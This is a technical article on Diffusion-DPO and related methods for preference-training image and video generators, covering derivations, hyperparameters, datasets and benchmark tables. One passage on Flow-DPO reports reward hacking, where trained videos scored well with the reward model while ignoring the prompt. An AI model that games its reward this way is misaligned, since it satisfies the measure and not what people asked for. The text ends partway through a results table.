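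To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes some of it and adds a little fresh noise. Each step is therefore a random draw from a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the network's prediction:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\; s_t^2 I\big)$$

In practice, samplers skip most of the 1,000 steps and use perhaps 20 to 50.

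The probability of a whole denoising path is easy to compute. It is the product of the probabilities of its steps, just as the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But a text has only one path, its own sequence of tokens, while countless denoising paths can end in the same image. The image's probability is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}$$

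This integral has no usable formula. A deterministic version of the sampler gives a probability, but this requires solving a differential equation for each image, which *FlowCPO* (2026) describes as too computationally demanding to do during training. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, add that gradients passed back through the whole sampling process can vanish or explode.

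### A reward for the whole path

Since path probabilities are available, Diffusion-DPO starts by giving a reward R to the path instead of the image. The objective is otherwise the one from RLHF:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big)$$

This penalty is stricter than the one in ordinary DPO, because it also applies when a model reaches the same images by a different route. The divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images.

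The rest of the algebra carries over. A path's implicit reward is β times the log ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and the normalising term again cancels within a pair. People judge only the finished image, so its reward is the average over the paths that could have produced it. The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

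where w marks the chosen image and l the rejected one. Lai and colleagues explain why nobody can train on this directly. The dataset contains only finished images, and there is no practical way to sample the paths by which the model would have reached them. Those paths also change whenever the model does, and each one needs hundreds of log probabilities from both models.

### Training on one step at a time

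The log ratio of a path is a sum over its steps, because both models start from the same distribution of noise. If Δ_t is the contribution of step t (the log ratio for the chosen image minus that for the rejected one), the sum equals the average of TΔ_t over all steps. The function −log σ is convex, so Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside it:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\beta T\Delta_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t)\big]$$

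Training can now use a single random step for each pair, but it minimises an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss, and the two can differ a lot. If there are only two steps, with βTΔ equal to 3 and −1, the average is 1, so the original loss is 0.31, but the bound is 0.68. In the original loss, a step that strongly favours the chosen image can offset one that favours the rejected image. Minimising the bound pushes every step to favour the chosen image, although people saw only the final images.

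The noisy image x_t should still come from a path that the model would have taken to the image in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues instead produce x_t by adding noise to that image. This replacement is exact only if the model's denoising perfectly reverses the noising. A well-trained base model comes close, but preference training can widen the gap, and any gap means that the new loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original. *EPO* (2025), which applies DPO to a generator of protein structures, makes the same replacement for the same reason.

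The replacement makes the remaining average easy to compute. Everything is Gaussian with the same variance, so the log ratio for a step reduces to a difference in denoising errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right] = -\lambda_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big)$$

*FlowCPO* describes the result as replacing an image's true log probability with the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds it. The margin is then built from differences between lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low.

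The weight λ_t depends on the step and on how the sampler adds noise, but the usual loss treats it as a constant. For example, *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) sets a factor from the noise schedule to 1. In a standard sampler, the exact weight is largest for nearly clean images, so a constant gives noisier steps more influence than the exact weight would. There was good precedent for using a constant, since dropping a similar weight had improved image quality in ordinary diffusion training.

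Write e for a denoising error, with a superscript for the image and a subscript for the model. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

B combines β, T and the constant weight, and most papers call it β. Four denoising errors replace DPO's four log probabilities. The loss falls when the trained model improves on the reference model by more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. Using the same noise and step for both images makes the comparison less random.

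Lai and colleagues end with a simpler version that omits the log-sigmoid. Without the log-sigmoid's weighting, the training steps do not shrink as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the same weighting from DPO could cause language models to degenerate.

### Why β is in the thousands

*Adjoint Matching* (2024) cites values of 2,000 to 5,000 for the original experiments, while 0.1 is typical for text. The table below compares case A, the first worked example of DPO, with an image pair that gives the same loss. The image errors are invented but plausible in size.

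| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss measures | Log probability of the answer | Average squared error in the predicted noise |
| Chosen output, reference → trained model | −52 → −50 | 0.15000 → 0.14992 |
| Rejected output, reference → trained model | −58 → −60 | 0.16000 → 0.16008 |
| Difference between the two changes | 4 | 0.00016 |
| β | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.513 |

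With β = 0.1, the image margin would be 0.000016, so the model would receive almost no signal about whether it had ranked the pair correctly. The loss would also be 0.513 if the error on the chosen image had risen by 0.00004 and the error on the rejected one by 0.00020.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, attribute the large values of β to the factor T, which is 1,000. Whether the code averages or sums the errors matters at least as much. Training code usually averages the squared error over all the numbers in the compressed image. Summing over the 16,384 numbers instead would turn the difference of 0.00016 into 2.6, and a β of about 0.15 would then give the same margin. A β of 2,500 therefore doesn't mean that the model stays thousands of times closer to its reference than a language model does. A setting from one codebase can also fail badly in another. The pseudo-code in one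 well-known paper on video generation sums the errors and halves β, so β = 2,500 would give a margin of over 3,000 in this example.

The gradient shows another effect of the large coefficient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = B\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta e^w_\theta - \nabla_\theta e^l_\theta\big]$$

where m is the margin. Each step is ordinary diffusion training on the chosen image and the reverse on the rejected one. B multiplies the whole gradient as well as setting how quickly the weight σ(−m) shrinks. Li and colleagues say this is why existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸.

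### Treating each denoising step as a decision

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, took a different route at about the same time. Their method, D3PO, treats denoising as a series of decisions. The current noisy image, the step number and the prompt form the situation, and the next, slightly cleaner image is the action. The probability of an action is the Gaussian above, so D3PO can put it straight into a DPO loss:

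$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

Working one step at a time saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that gradients take about 6 gigabytes per step, even when training only small adapters, and more than 100 gigabytes for a whole path.

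D3PO uses the steps the model took, so it doesn't need to replace them with the noising process. But it must record every intermediate image during generation, which rules out existing datasets of finished images. It also assumes every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other one, though a path could easily contain a poor step that later steps repaired.

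The cancellation that DPO relies on is also doubtful here. At each step, the normalising term depends on the current noisy image as well as the prompt. It cancels at the start, when both paths begin from the same noise, but generally not afterwards. Yang and colleagues leave the term out of their formula for the best policy. Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem because its normalising term covers the whole path and depends only on the prompt.

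The results were good all the same. In one experiment with Stable Diffusion, the model made two images for each of 4,000 prompts per round, and 16 people chose the one that fitted the prompt better. After ten rounds, five raters compared images from four models on 300 new prompts:

| Model | Share of human preferences (%) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 | 0.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred images | 11.0 | 0.08 |
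| Fine-tuning weighted by a reward model | 18.7 | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7 | 0.27 |

ImageReward is an automatic scorer trained on people's choices between images. D3PO reduced the number of deformed hands and unsafe images, two problems for which no good reward model existed.

Wu, Si and colleagues (2025) classify D3PO as an offline method in their survey, *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*. But in the D3PO experiments, people labelled new images in every round and the latest model became the reference for the next round, so the training was effectively online. This required some 40,000 human comparisons for one goal, whereas Diffusion-DPO can reuse a public dataset.

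### Models that predict velocity

Most newer image generators use flow matching, usually in a form called rectified flow. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

The network predicts v, the velocity along that line, and the sampler follows the predictions from noise back to an image. If the network's velocity is wrong by some amount, the noise it implies is wrong by (1 − t) times that amount. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used this relation to convert the Diffusion-DPO loss into Flow-DPO:

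$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\big[(u^w_\theta - u^w_{\text{ref}}) - (u^l_\theta - u^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\right), \qquad \beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

Here u is the squared error in the predicted velocity. The factor (1 − t)² is close to 1 for nearly clean images and close to 0 for nearly pure noise.

The team got better results by ignoring that factor and keeping β constant. They trained a video generator with 1 billion parameters on pairs labelled by a reward model, then used the same reward model to compare its videos with the original model's. These are win rates on one set of prompts:

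| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

With the derived factor, the videos scored well on looks but often ignored the prompt. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to overfitting at high noise levels. The formula makes that explanation plausible, because the factor is 0.01 at t = 0.9, so the gap in errors must be 100 times as large as at t = 0 before the loss levels off. Judging with the reward model favours methods that exploit it, but human raters also preferred the constant-β model to the original.

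*Adjoint Matching* had earlier adapted the loss to flow matching, but its DPO-trained model did worse than the original. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the derived factor. *Adjoint Matching* points to the pairs, which came from the model being trained and contained imperfect samples, whereas Wallace and colleagues had used a curated dataset. Either explanation could be right, since nobody has repeated the experiment changing only the factor or only the pairs.

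Theory doesn't settle which weight is correct. A flow-matching sampler is normally deterministic, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues get around this by describing an equivalent sampler that adds noise of size g at each step. Their derivation leads to the same difference of velocity errors, but with the weight

$$\frac{\beta T}{2}\left(\frac{1}{g}+\frac{(1-t)\,g}{2t}\right)^2$$

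The amount of noise g can vary with t and can be chosen freely, so the weight can be too. They also use a constant in practice.

### The first experiments

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 851,000 human comparisons between images, many of which came from early models. Their raters compared images from SDXL before and after training, and favoured the trained model on all three questions they were asked: which image they preferred overall, which looked better regardless of the prompt, and which fitted the prompt better.

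Automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that DPO mainly improved the images' appearance. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the DPO-trained version beat the original 67.3% of the time according to PickScore and 62.2% according to an aesthetic scorer, but only 53.6% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. PickScore was trained on the Pick-a-Pic data, so it probably favours a model trained on the same data.

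### Would imitating the preferred images do as well?

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen images is simpler, and on the older model it worked better. Li and colleagues compared the two methods using several automatic scorers. These are the results on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, where HPSv3 is another scorer trained on human comparisons:

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
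|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2075 | 3.71 | 0.2229 | 6.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2137 | 4.73 | 0.2171 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 4.38 | 0.2271 | 7.16 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO on all six scorers and all three sets of prompts. On SDXL, fine-tuning made the model worse, while Diffusion-DPO improved it. *InPO* (2025) found the same pattern and attributes it to data quality. Many of the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are worse than what SDXL already produces, so imitating them lowers the quality of its output, but a comparison can still show which of two mediocre images is better.

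The damage to SDXL may depend on the training settings. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning raised SDXL's scores in 10 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a little. Diffusion-DPO still scored higher than fine-tuning in all 15.

Rejected images may still be useful for training Stable Diffusion 1.5, despite fine-tuning's lead there. Li and colleagues' method, Linear-DPO, also learns from both images, and it beat fine-tuning on every scorer and set of prompts for that model. It removes the factor B that multiplies the gradient, which allows the learning rate normally used for fine-tuning, and it lets the reference model slowly follow the trained one. It also replaces the weight σ(−m) with a linear function of the margin m, which Li and colleagues present as the main improvement. But the two weights are very similar over most of the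 range that matters. At a margin of 1, the original weight is 0.27 and the linear one is 0.30. At a margin of 2, they are 0.12 and 0.10. Larger updates and the moving reference seem more likely to explain most of the gain, in which case ordinary Diffusion-DPO may have changed the smaller model too little during training.

### The models that came next

Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image have since replaced both original models as the leading open image generators. Stable Diffusion 3's developers applied Diffusion-DPO to versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters, training only adapters for a few thousand steps. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that people preferred the results in a small study with 128 prompts, and that the images generally looked better and contained fewer misspelt words. *ColorFLUX*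 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the velocity form on FLUX to colour old photographs. The chosen images are naturally coloured photos, and the rejected ones are copies with altered brightness, contrast and saturation, so the pairs need no human labels.

Researchers still test new methods on the older models. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on data derived from 7,459 human comparisons between images from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The chosen images come from stronger generators than the models being trained, so the explanation for SDXL's decline after fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic wouldn't apply here.

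## Choosing image pairs and denoising steps

Most experiments with Diffusion-DPO use Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which each label records only which of two finished images a person preferred. The loss applies that label to the whole image and to every denoising step. Researchers have tried to improve the method by choosing better pairs and by working out which steps and regions each label should apply to.

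### What the Pick-a-Pic labels record

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the comparisons through a web app. They recruited users on social media instead of paying crowd workers. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, so a good image could win several comparisons in a row. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of SDXL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The second version of the dataset has 58,960 prompts (*FestDPO*, 2026), with about 14 comparisons for each.

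Users judged images for their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant, while other people have to guess. Friends and colleagues whom Kirstain et al. asked to predict users' choices scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guesses (a tie can count as half right).

The labels don't record why an image won. It may be more beautiful, match the prompt better or have fewer defects, and these qualities can conflict. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cat jumping on a dog. The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body.

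*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how common such conflicts are. Nearly half of the winning images in Pick-a-Pic had a lower aesthetic score than the losing ones, and about 40% matched the prompt less well according to CLIP. More than 70% were worse on at least one measure. Two unrelated scorers with those error rates would give about the same result, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. The figure may therefore reflect how poorly the scorers predict people's choices as much as real conflicts between beauty and fidelity.

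### Reward models as labellers

Developers can also have a reward model label the pairs. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on their data and tested it against other scorers on 500 new comparisons. HPS and ImageReward also learned from human choices, but from other datasets.

| Judge | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 56.8 |
| CLIP | 60.8 |
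| ImageReward | 61.1 |
| HPS | 66.7 |
| People who hadn't written the prompt | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

PickScore's lead over people could be due to chance, and it had the advantage of being trained on data from the same app. It also sometimes scores a more attractive image above one that matches the prompt better. Still, it seems good at picking the best of many images. When it was used to select from images made with different noise and slightly different prompts, people preferred the highest-scoring image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

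*InPO* relabelled Pick-a-Pic with PickScore and HPS, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the new labels. The model's PickScore and HPS results improved further, but this is weak evidence of better images because the same scorers provided the labels.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can score several qualities separately. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), the image generator FLUX.2-Klein-4B makes five images for each prompt during online DPO, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores them on nine dimensions. A penalty discourages pairs of nearly identical images. But DPO needs a single ranking of the images, so developers have to decide how much weight to give beauty relative to fidelity.

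One way to avoid that decision is to keep only the pairs in which one image is better in every respect. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emotion-Director* for images meant to convey an emotion. They generated 16 images for each of about 80,000 prompts and scored them for beauty, match to the prompt and human preference. A classifier and GPT-4o filtered the images by emotion before 11 experts scored the rest. The chosen image had to win on every measure, which left 20,848 pairs.

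### A pair with a missing cat

Suppose a prompt asks for a bicycle and a cat. Image A has crisp, realistic detail but no cat. Image B has both objects, but its textures are smeared. Suppose A scores 3 points more than B for detail, and the missing cat lowers its score by 2. A's total score is then 1 point higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model 73% of people prefer it.

The early denoising steps, when the image is mostly noise, settle the layout. The late ones settle the detail. If many people label this pair, the Diffusion-DPO loss is lowest when the margin is 1 at every step:

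| Steps | What they mostly settle | A's score minus B's on this alone | Who would prefer A on this alone | Margin from the global label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Whether there is a cat | −2 | 12% | 1 |
| Late | How crisp the detail is | 3 | 95% | 1 |

The global label therefore trains the model to leave out the cat in the early steps. With a separate label for each stage, the margins would be −2 and 3, so the model would learn to combine B's layout with A's detail.

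In other pairs, the image with the missing object loses, which trains the model to include the object. These pairs seem to have more effect than pairs like this one, since Diffusion-DPO makes SDXL better at including the objects a prompt names, but conflicting pairs still waste some of the training.

Earlier methods addressed part of this problem. For example, Wu and colleagues describe one that gives early steps more weight, but it wouldn't help here because it would strengthen the wrong lesson about the cat.

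### Comparing images at each step

Liang and colleagues' method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), makes new pairs during generation. At each step, the model produces four slightly cleaner versions of the current noisy image. A preference model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. The loss is the same as D3PO's, except that both images in the pair come from the same noisy image x_t. The normalising term depends only on x_t and the prompt, so it cancels at every step, which it generally doesn't in D3PO.

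Generation then continues from one of the four versions, chosen at random. Always continuing from the best version, or always from the worst, made Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse than before training.

Versions made from the same noisy image share most of their layout, so SPO mainly teaches detail. It would never compare A with B, but it might compare two versions of A, neither with a cat, and teach the model to prefer the crisper one. This avoids teaching the wrong lesson about the cat, but it doesn't teach the model to include a cat.

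The preference model has a related weakness. To train it, Liang and colleagues added equal noise to both images in a Pick-a-Pic pair and kept the original label. In the example, heavy noise would hide A's better detail but not the missing cat, making the label wrong. SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter of the steps. Including those steps lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 21.43 to 19.77, below the original model's 20.53.

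### Reward models that read noisy images

Latent preference optimisation (LPO), introduced in the 2025 work on noise-aware reward models, also compares versions of the same noisy image, but uses a different scorer. SPO's scorer first estimates the finished image, and that estimate is very blurred at early steps. LPO turns a diffusion model into the scorer. Diffusion models already process noisy images at every step, so this one can score them without first converting them into pictures.

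LPO's developers also filtered the scorer's training data. They kept a pair only if the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser on two automatic measures and was not much worse on the aesthetic score. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. The filter would probably remove the pair with the missing cat. Filtering raised the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 45.7 to 48.4 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Also requiring the winner to have the higher aesthetic score produced more attractive images but lowered the GenEval score to 45.8.

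These are LPO's results on SDXL. The GPU hours include training the scorer:

| Training | Aesthetic score | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.92 | 49.4 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.94 | 57.8 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 6.34 | 50.5 | 234 |
| LPO | 6.36 | 59.3 | 92 |

SPO mostly improved appearance and Diffusion-DPO mostly improved the match to the prompt, while LPO improved both. Liang and colleagues found the same trade-off between SPO and Diffusion-DPO in their own tests. But they estimated Diffusion-DPO's training time for SDXL at 4,800 GPU hours, nearly twice the figure here.

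The early steps mattered most. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the noisiest quarter of the steps gave a GenEval score of 48.3, almost the same as training on all of them. Training on only the cleanest quarter gave 40.1, below the original model's 42.6. SPO's poor results at early steps are therefore probably due to its scorer rather than the steps themselves.

LPO's scorer must use the same compressed image format as the model it trains. A scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same format, but it lowered SDXL's GenEval score from 49.4 to 40.9.

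### Finding the noisy image behind a finished one

*InPO* keeps the original pairs and labels but changes the noisy images used in training. Diffusion-DPO makes noisy images by adding random noise to a finished image, although the model might never have produced the finished image from them. InPO instead runs a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image, usually for ten steps, to find a noisy image from which the model could produce something close to the finished one. Training then adjusts the model's prediction for that noisy image.

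Each update takes more computation, but InPO needs only 400 of them. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 57.6 GPU hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. InPO's images also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's on HPS in 84.1% of comparisons. However, InPO started from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred images, and it beat that model in only 58.9% of comparisons. When InPO started from the original model instead, its median HPS score was still higher than Diffusion-DPO's, so the earlier fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole gain.

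On SDXL, which had no such head start, InPO beat Diffusion-DPO on HPS in 65.8% of comparisons but on CLIP in only 46.9%. Better noisy images don't help identify what a preference label is based on. In the example of the missing cat, InPO would still push every step towards A.

### Weighting regions, steps and words

Token-oriented preference optimisation (ToPO), from September 2026, is designed to find the relevant parts of an image pair without a reward model (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). *ToPO* gives the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One image may be preferred because its number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO also trains the model on differences in the background and the robot's pose.

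ToPO calculates its weights in three stages:

1. It adds the same noise to both images and measures the frozen reference model's denoising error at each location, at four noise levels. Places and steps where the two images' errors differ most get more weight.
2. It uses the model's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to regions of the image, to find the words associated with those differences.
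3. It raises the weight of the regions linked to those words.

The weights then go into the Diffusion-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ToPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, w_t\,(\delta^w - \delta^l)\big), \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s W_s\,\big(e_{\text{ref},s} - e_{\theta,s}\big)$$

Here e is the denoising error at location s, W_s is the weight of that location, w_t is the weight of the step and N is the number of locations. Xu and colleagues also add a small term based on the average of the two images.

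All the weights are positive, so they change how much the model learns from each region but not which image it learns to favour. Suppose the cat in image B fills a quarter of the picture. With equal weights, that region accounts for a quarter of the margin. If ToPO gives it a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 2/3, it accounts for half. This would help if image B had won, but it lost, so the model would learn even more strongly to leave out the cat. It is also hard to predict which region ToPO would link to "cat", because ToPO takes the cross-attention from the preferred image, which has no cat.

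In a blind test, 16 people preferred ToPO's SDXL images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons overall, and in 65.3% when judging how well the images matched the prompt. The automatic scores were closer. Both models had a PickScore of about 22.3, and the average GenEval score was 61.7% for ToPO and 59.2% for Diffusion-DPO.

One experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises doubts about why ToPO works. Xu and colleagues replaced the weights with equal ones, or kept their values but assigned them to random places:

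| Weights | PickScore | GenEval average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 21.24 | 47.1 |
| Shuffled | 21.38 | 49.3 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 50.9 |

The paper concludes that the gains depend on where the weights go, but shuffled weights, which no longer matched the relevant regions, still achieved about half of the improvement. Each row comes from a single training run, so the differences may also be partly due to chance.

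### Making new pairs from the preferred image

In November 2026, Bansal and colleagues proposed PrefLens to recover "local" preferences hidden in a single label. "Local" here refers to images close to the preferred one, not to regions within it. PrefLens makes 100 altered copies of each preferred image, each with 3 to 11 random changes, such as blur, colour shifts, twisting or erasing a region. It scores the copies with ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, discards those whose scores are too close to the original's, and selects a varied set from the rest. Each selected copy is paired with the original, with the copy as the rejected image and the original as the chosen one.

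The table shows win rates against the untrained model after Diffusion-DPO, averaged over five automatic scorers:

| Training pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons | 50.1 | 47.3 |
| All altered copies | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| Selected altered copies | 69.2 | 73.7 |

Two of the five scorers also selected the copies, but results improved on the other three too. Three human annotators ranked images from the untrained SDXL, the version trained on the human pairs and the version trained on PrefLens pairs. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, they ranked the PrefLens version first 60.3% of the time.

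The altered copies have to differ enough from the original images. With copies from AugMix, an existing image-alteration method, SDXL's average win rate fell to 20.0%. Bansal and colleagues found that many of these copies looked almost the same as the originals. The refusal experiment with language models had a similar problem, because many pairs contained two refusals.

It is less clear that PrefLens recovers hidden human preferences. It discards the image that the person rejected, and most people would prefer a clean image to a distorted copy whatever their taste. The team's other methods of altering images also all started from preferred images, so the results don't show how much the original human choice contributed. In the example, PrefLens would compare A with damaged versions of A and teach the model nothing about the cat. If B had won, comparing it with a copy with the cat erased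 would have been very useful.

### Where DPO comes in production models

The developers of Qwen-Image, an open image model released in August 2025, used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and a smaller round of GRPO. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways of making the pairs, both starting with several images generated from different random noise:

- **Without a reference image.** Annotators pick the best and worst images, or mark all of them as unsatisfactory.
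- **With a reference image.** Annotators compare the generated images with a high-quality reference. If there is a large difference, the worst generated image becomes the rejected one and the reference serves as the chosen one.

The loss is the velocity form of Diffusion-DPO with a constant β. The developers used DPO for the larger stage because it can learn from fixed data and takes less compute. They then used GRPO with a reward model for finer adjustments. The two stages together raised the GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91, but the report doesn't give DPO's share of the gain.

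LongCat-Image, from December 2025, was also trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning. According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developers discarded images that scored 3 and paired those that scored 4 or 5 with those that scored 1 or 2. They used DPO mainly to correct structural defects, and report that it significantly reduced the rate of bad images. Leaving out the middle scores makes each label more reliable, but a single score still combines beauty, fidelity and defects.

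Newer recipes rely more on online reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a human-feedback stage that uses a form of GRPO with several reward models, including one for how well an image matches its prompt. The developers adjust the weight of each reward during training so that no single quality dominates. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats DPO and GRPO as the offline and online versions of the same approach, although online DPO doesn't fit that division.

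Human comparisons are still useful in these recipes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on people's votes between pairs of images, then uses it to score new images during reinforcement learning of FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. Each round uses 1,152 new images, 24 for each of 48 prompts, so the image model can learn from far more images than people could compare.

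## When preference training makes images worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at both images in a pair. As with likelihood displacement in language models, all that matters is that the rejected output gets worse by more than the chosen one. Here is how this could look with β = 2,500 and the starting errors from the earlier example:

| | Start | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
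| Error, chosen image | 0.15000 | 0.15004 | 0.15100 |
| Error, rejected image | 0.16000 | 0.16020 | 0.16200 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.079 |

By the late stage, the loss has fallen by almost 90%, but the model predicts the noise in both images less accurately than it did before training.

This can do more damage than displacement does in text. In text, any probability the pair loses goes to other answers, but denoising errors have no fixed total, so they can rise for every image at once. The rejected image's error also has no upper limit, and training can raise it by harming the model's general ability to remove noise.

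### Protecting the chosen image

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found this pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. The margin grew as intended, but both errors tended to rise over 2,000 steps. With longer training, the images developed oversaturated colours and strange textures. The images' PickScore and HPS results improved at first, then levelled off or fell.

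Their remedy shrinks the rejected image's part of each update. Write e^w and e^l for the errors on the chosen and rejected images, and λ for the weight on the rejected one. Leaving out the factor that DPO applies to both images equally, a training step of size η changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla e^w - \lambda\nabla e^l\big)$$

For a small step, the change in the chosen image's error is approximately

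$$\Delta e^w \approx \nabla e^w\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla e^w\|^2 - \lambda\,\nabla e^w\cdot\nabla e^l\big)$$

The error doesn't rise as long as the bracket is at least zero. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or negative, any λ will do. If it is positive, the condition is

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla e^w\|^2}{\nabla e^w\cdot\nabla e^l}$$

Suppose the squared length of the chosen image's gradient is 1 and the inner product is 1.6. Ordinary DPO has λ = 1, so the chosen image's error rises by 0.6η. At λ = 0.625 the error stays the same, and at λ = 0.25 it falls by 0.6η.

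Computing the exact limit is slow, because it needs separate gradients for every parameter in the network. Fu and colleagues use the errors in the predicted noise instead:

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}, \qquad g = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$$

The method keeps λ between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when the inner product isn't positive. The number μ is a safety margin for the approximation. A training step took 184 seconds with this version, compared with 183 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 314 with the exact gradients.

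These are the average scores on one set of prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
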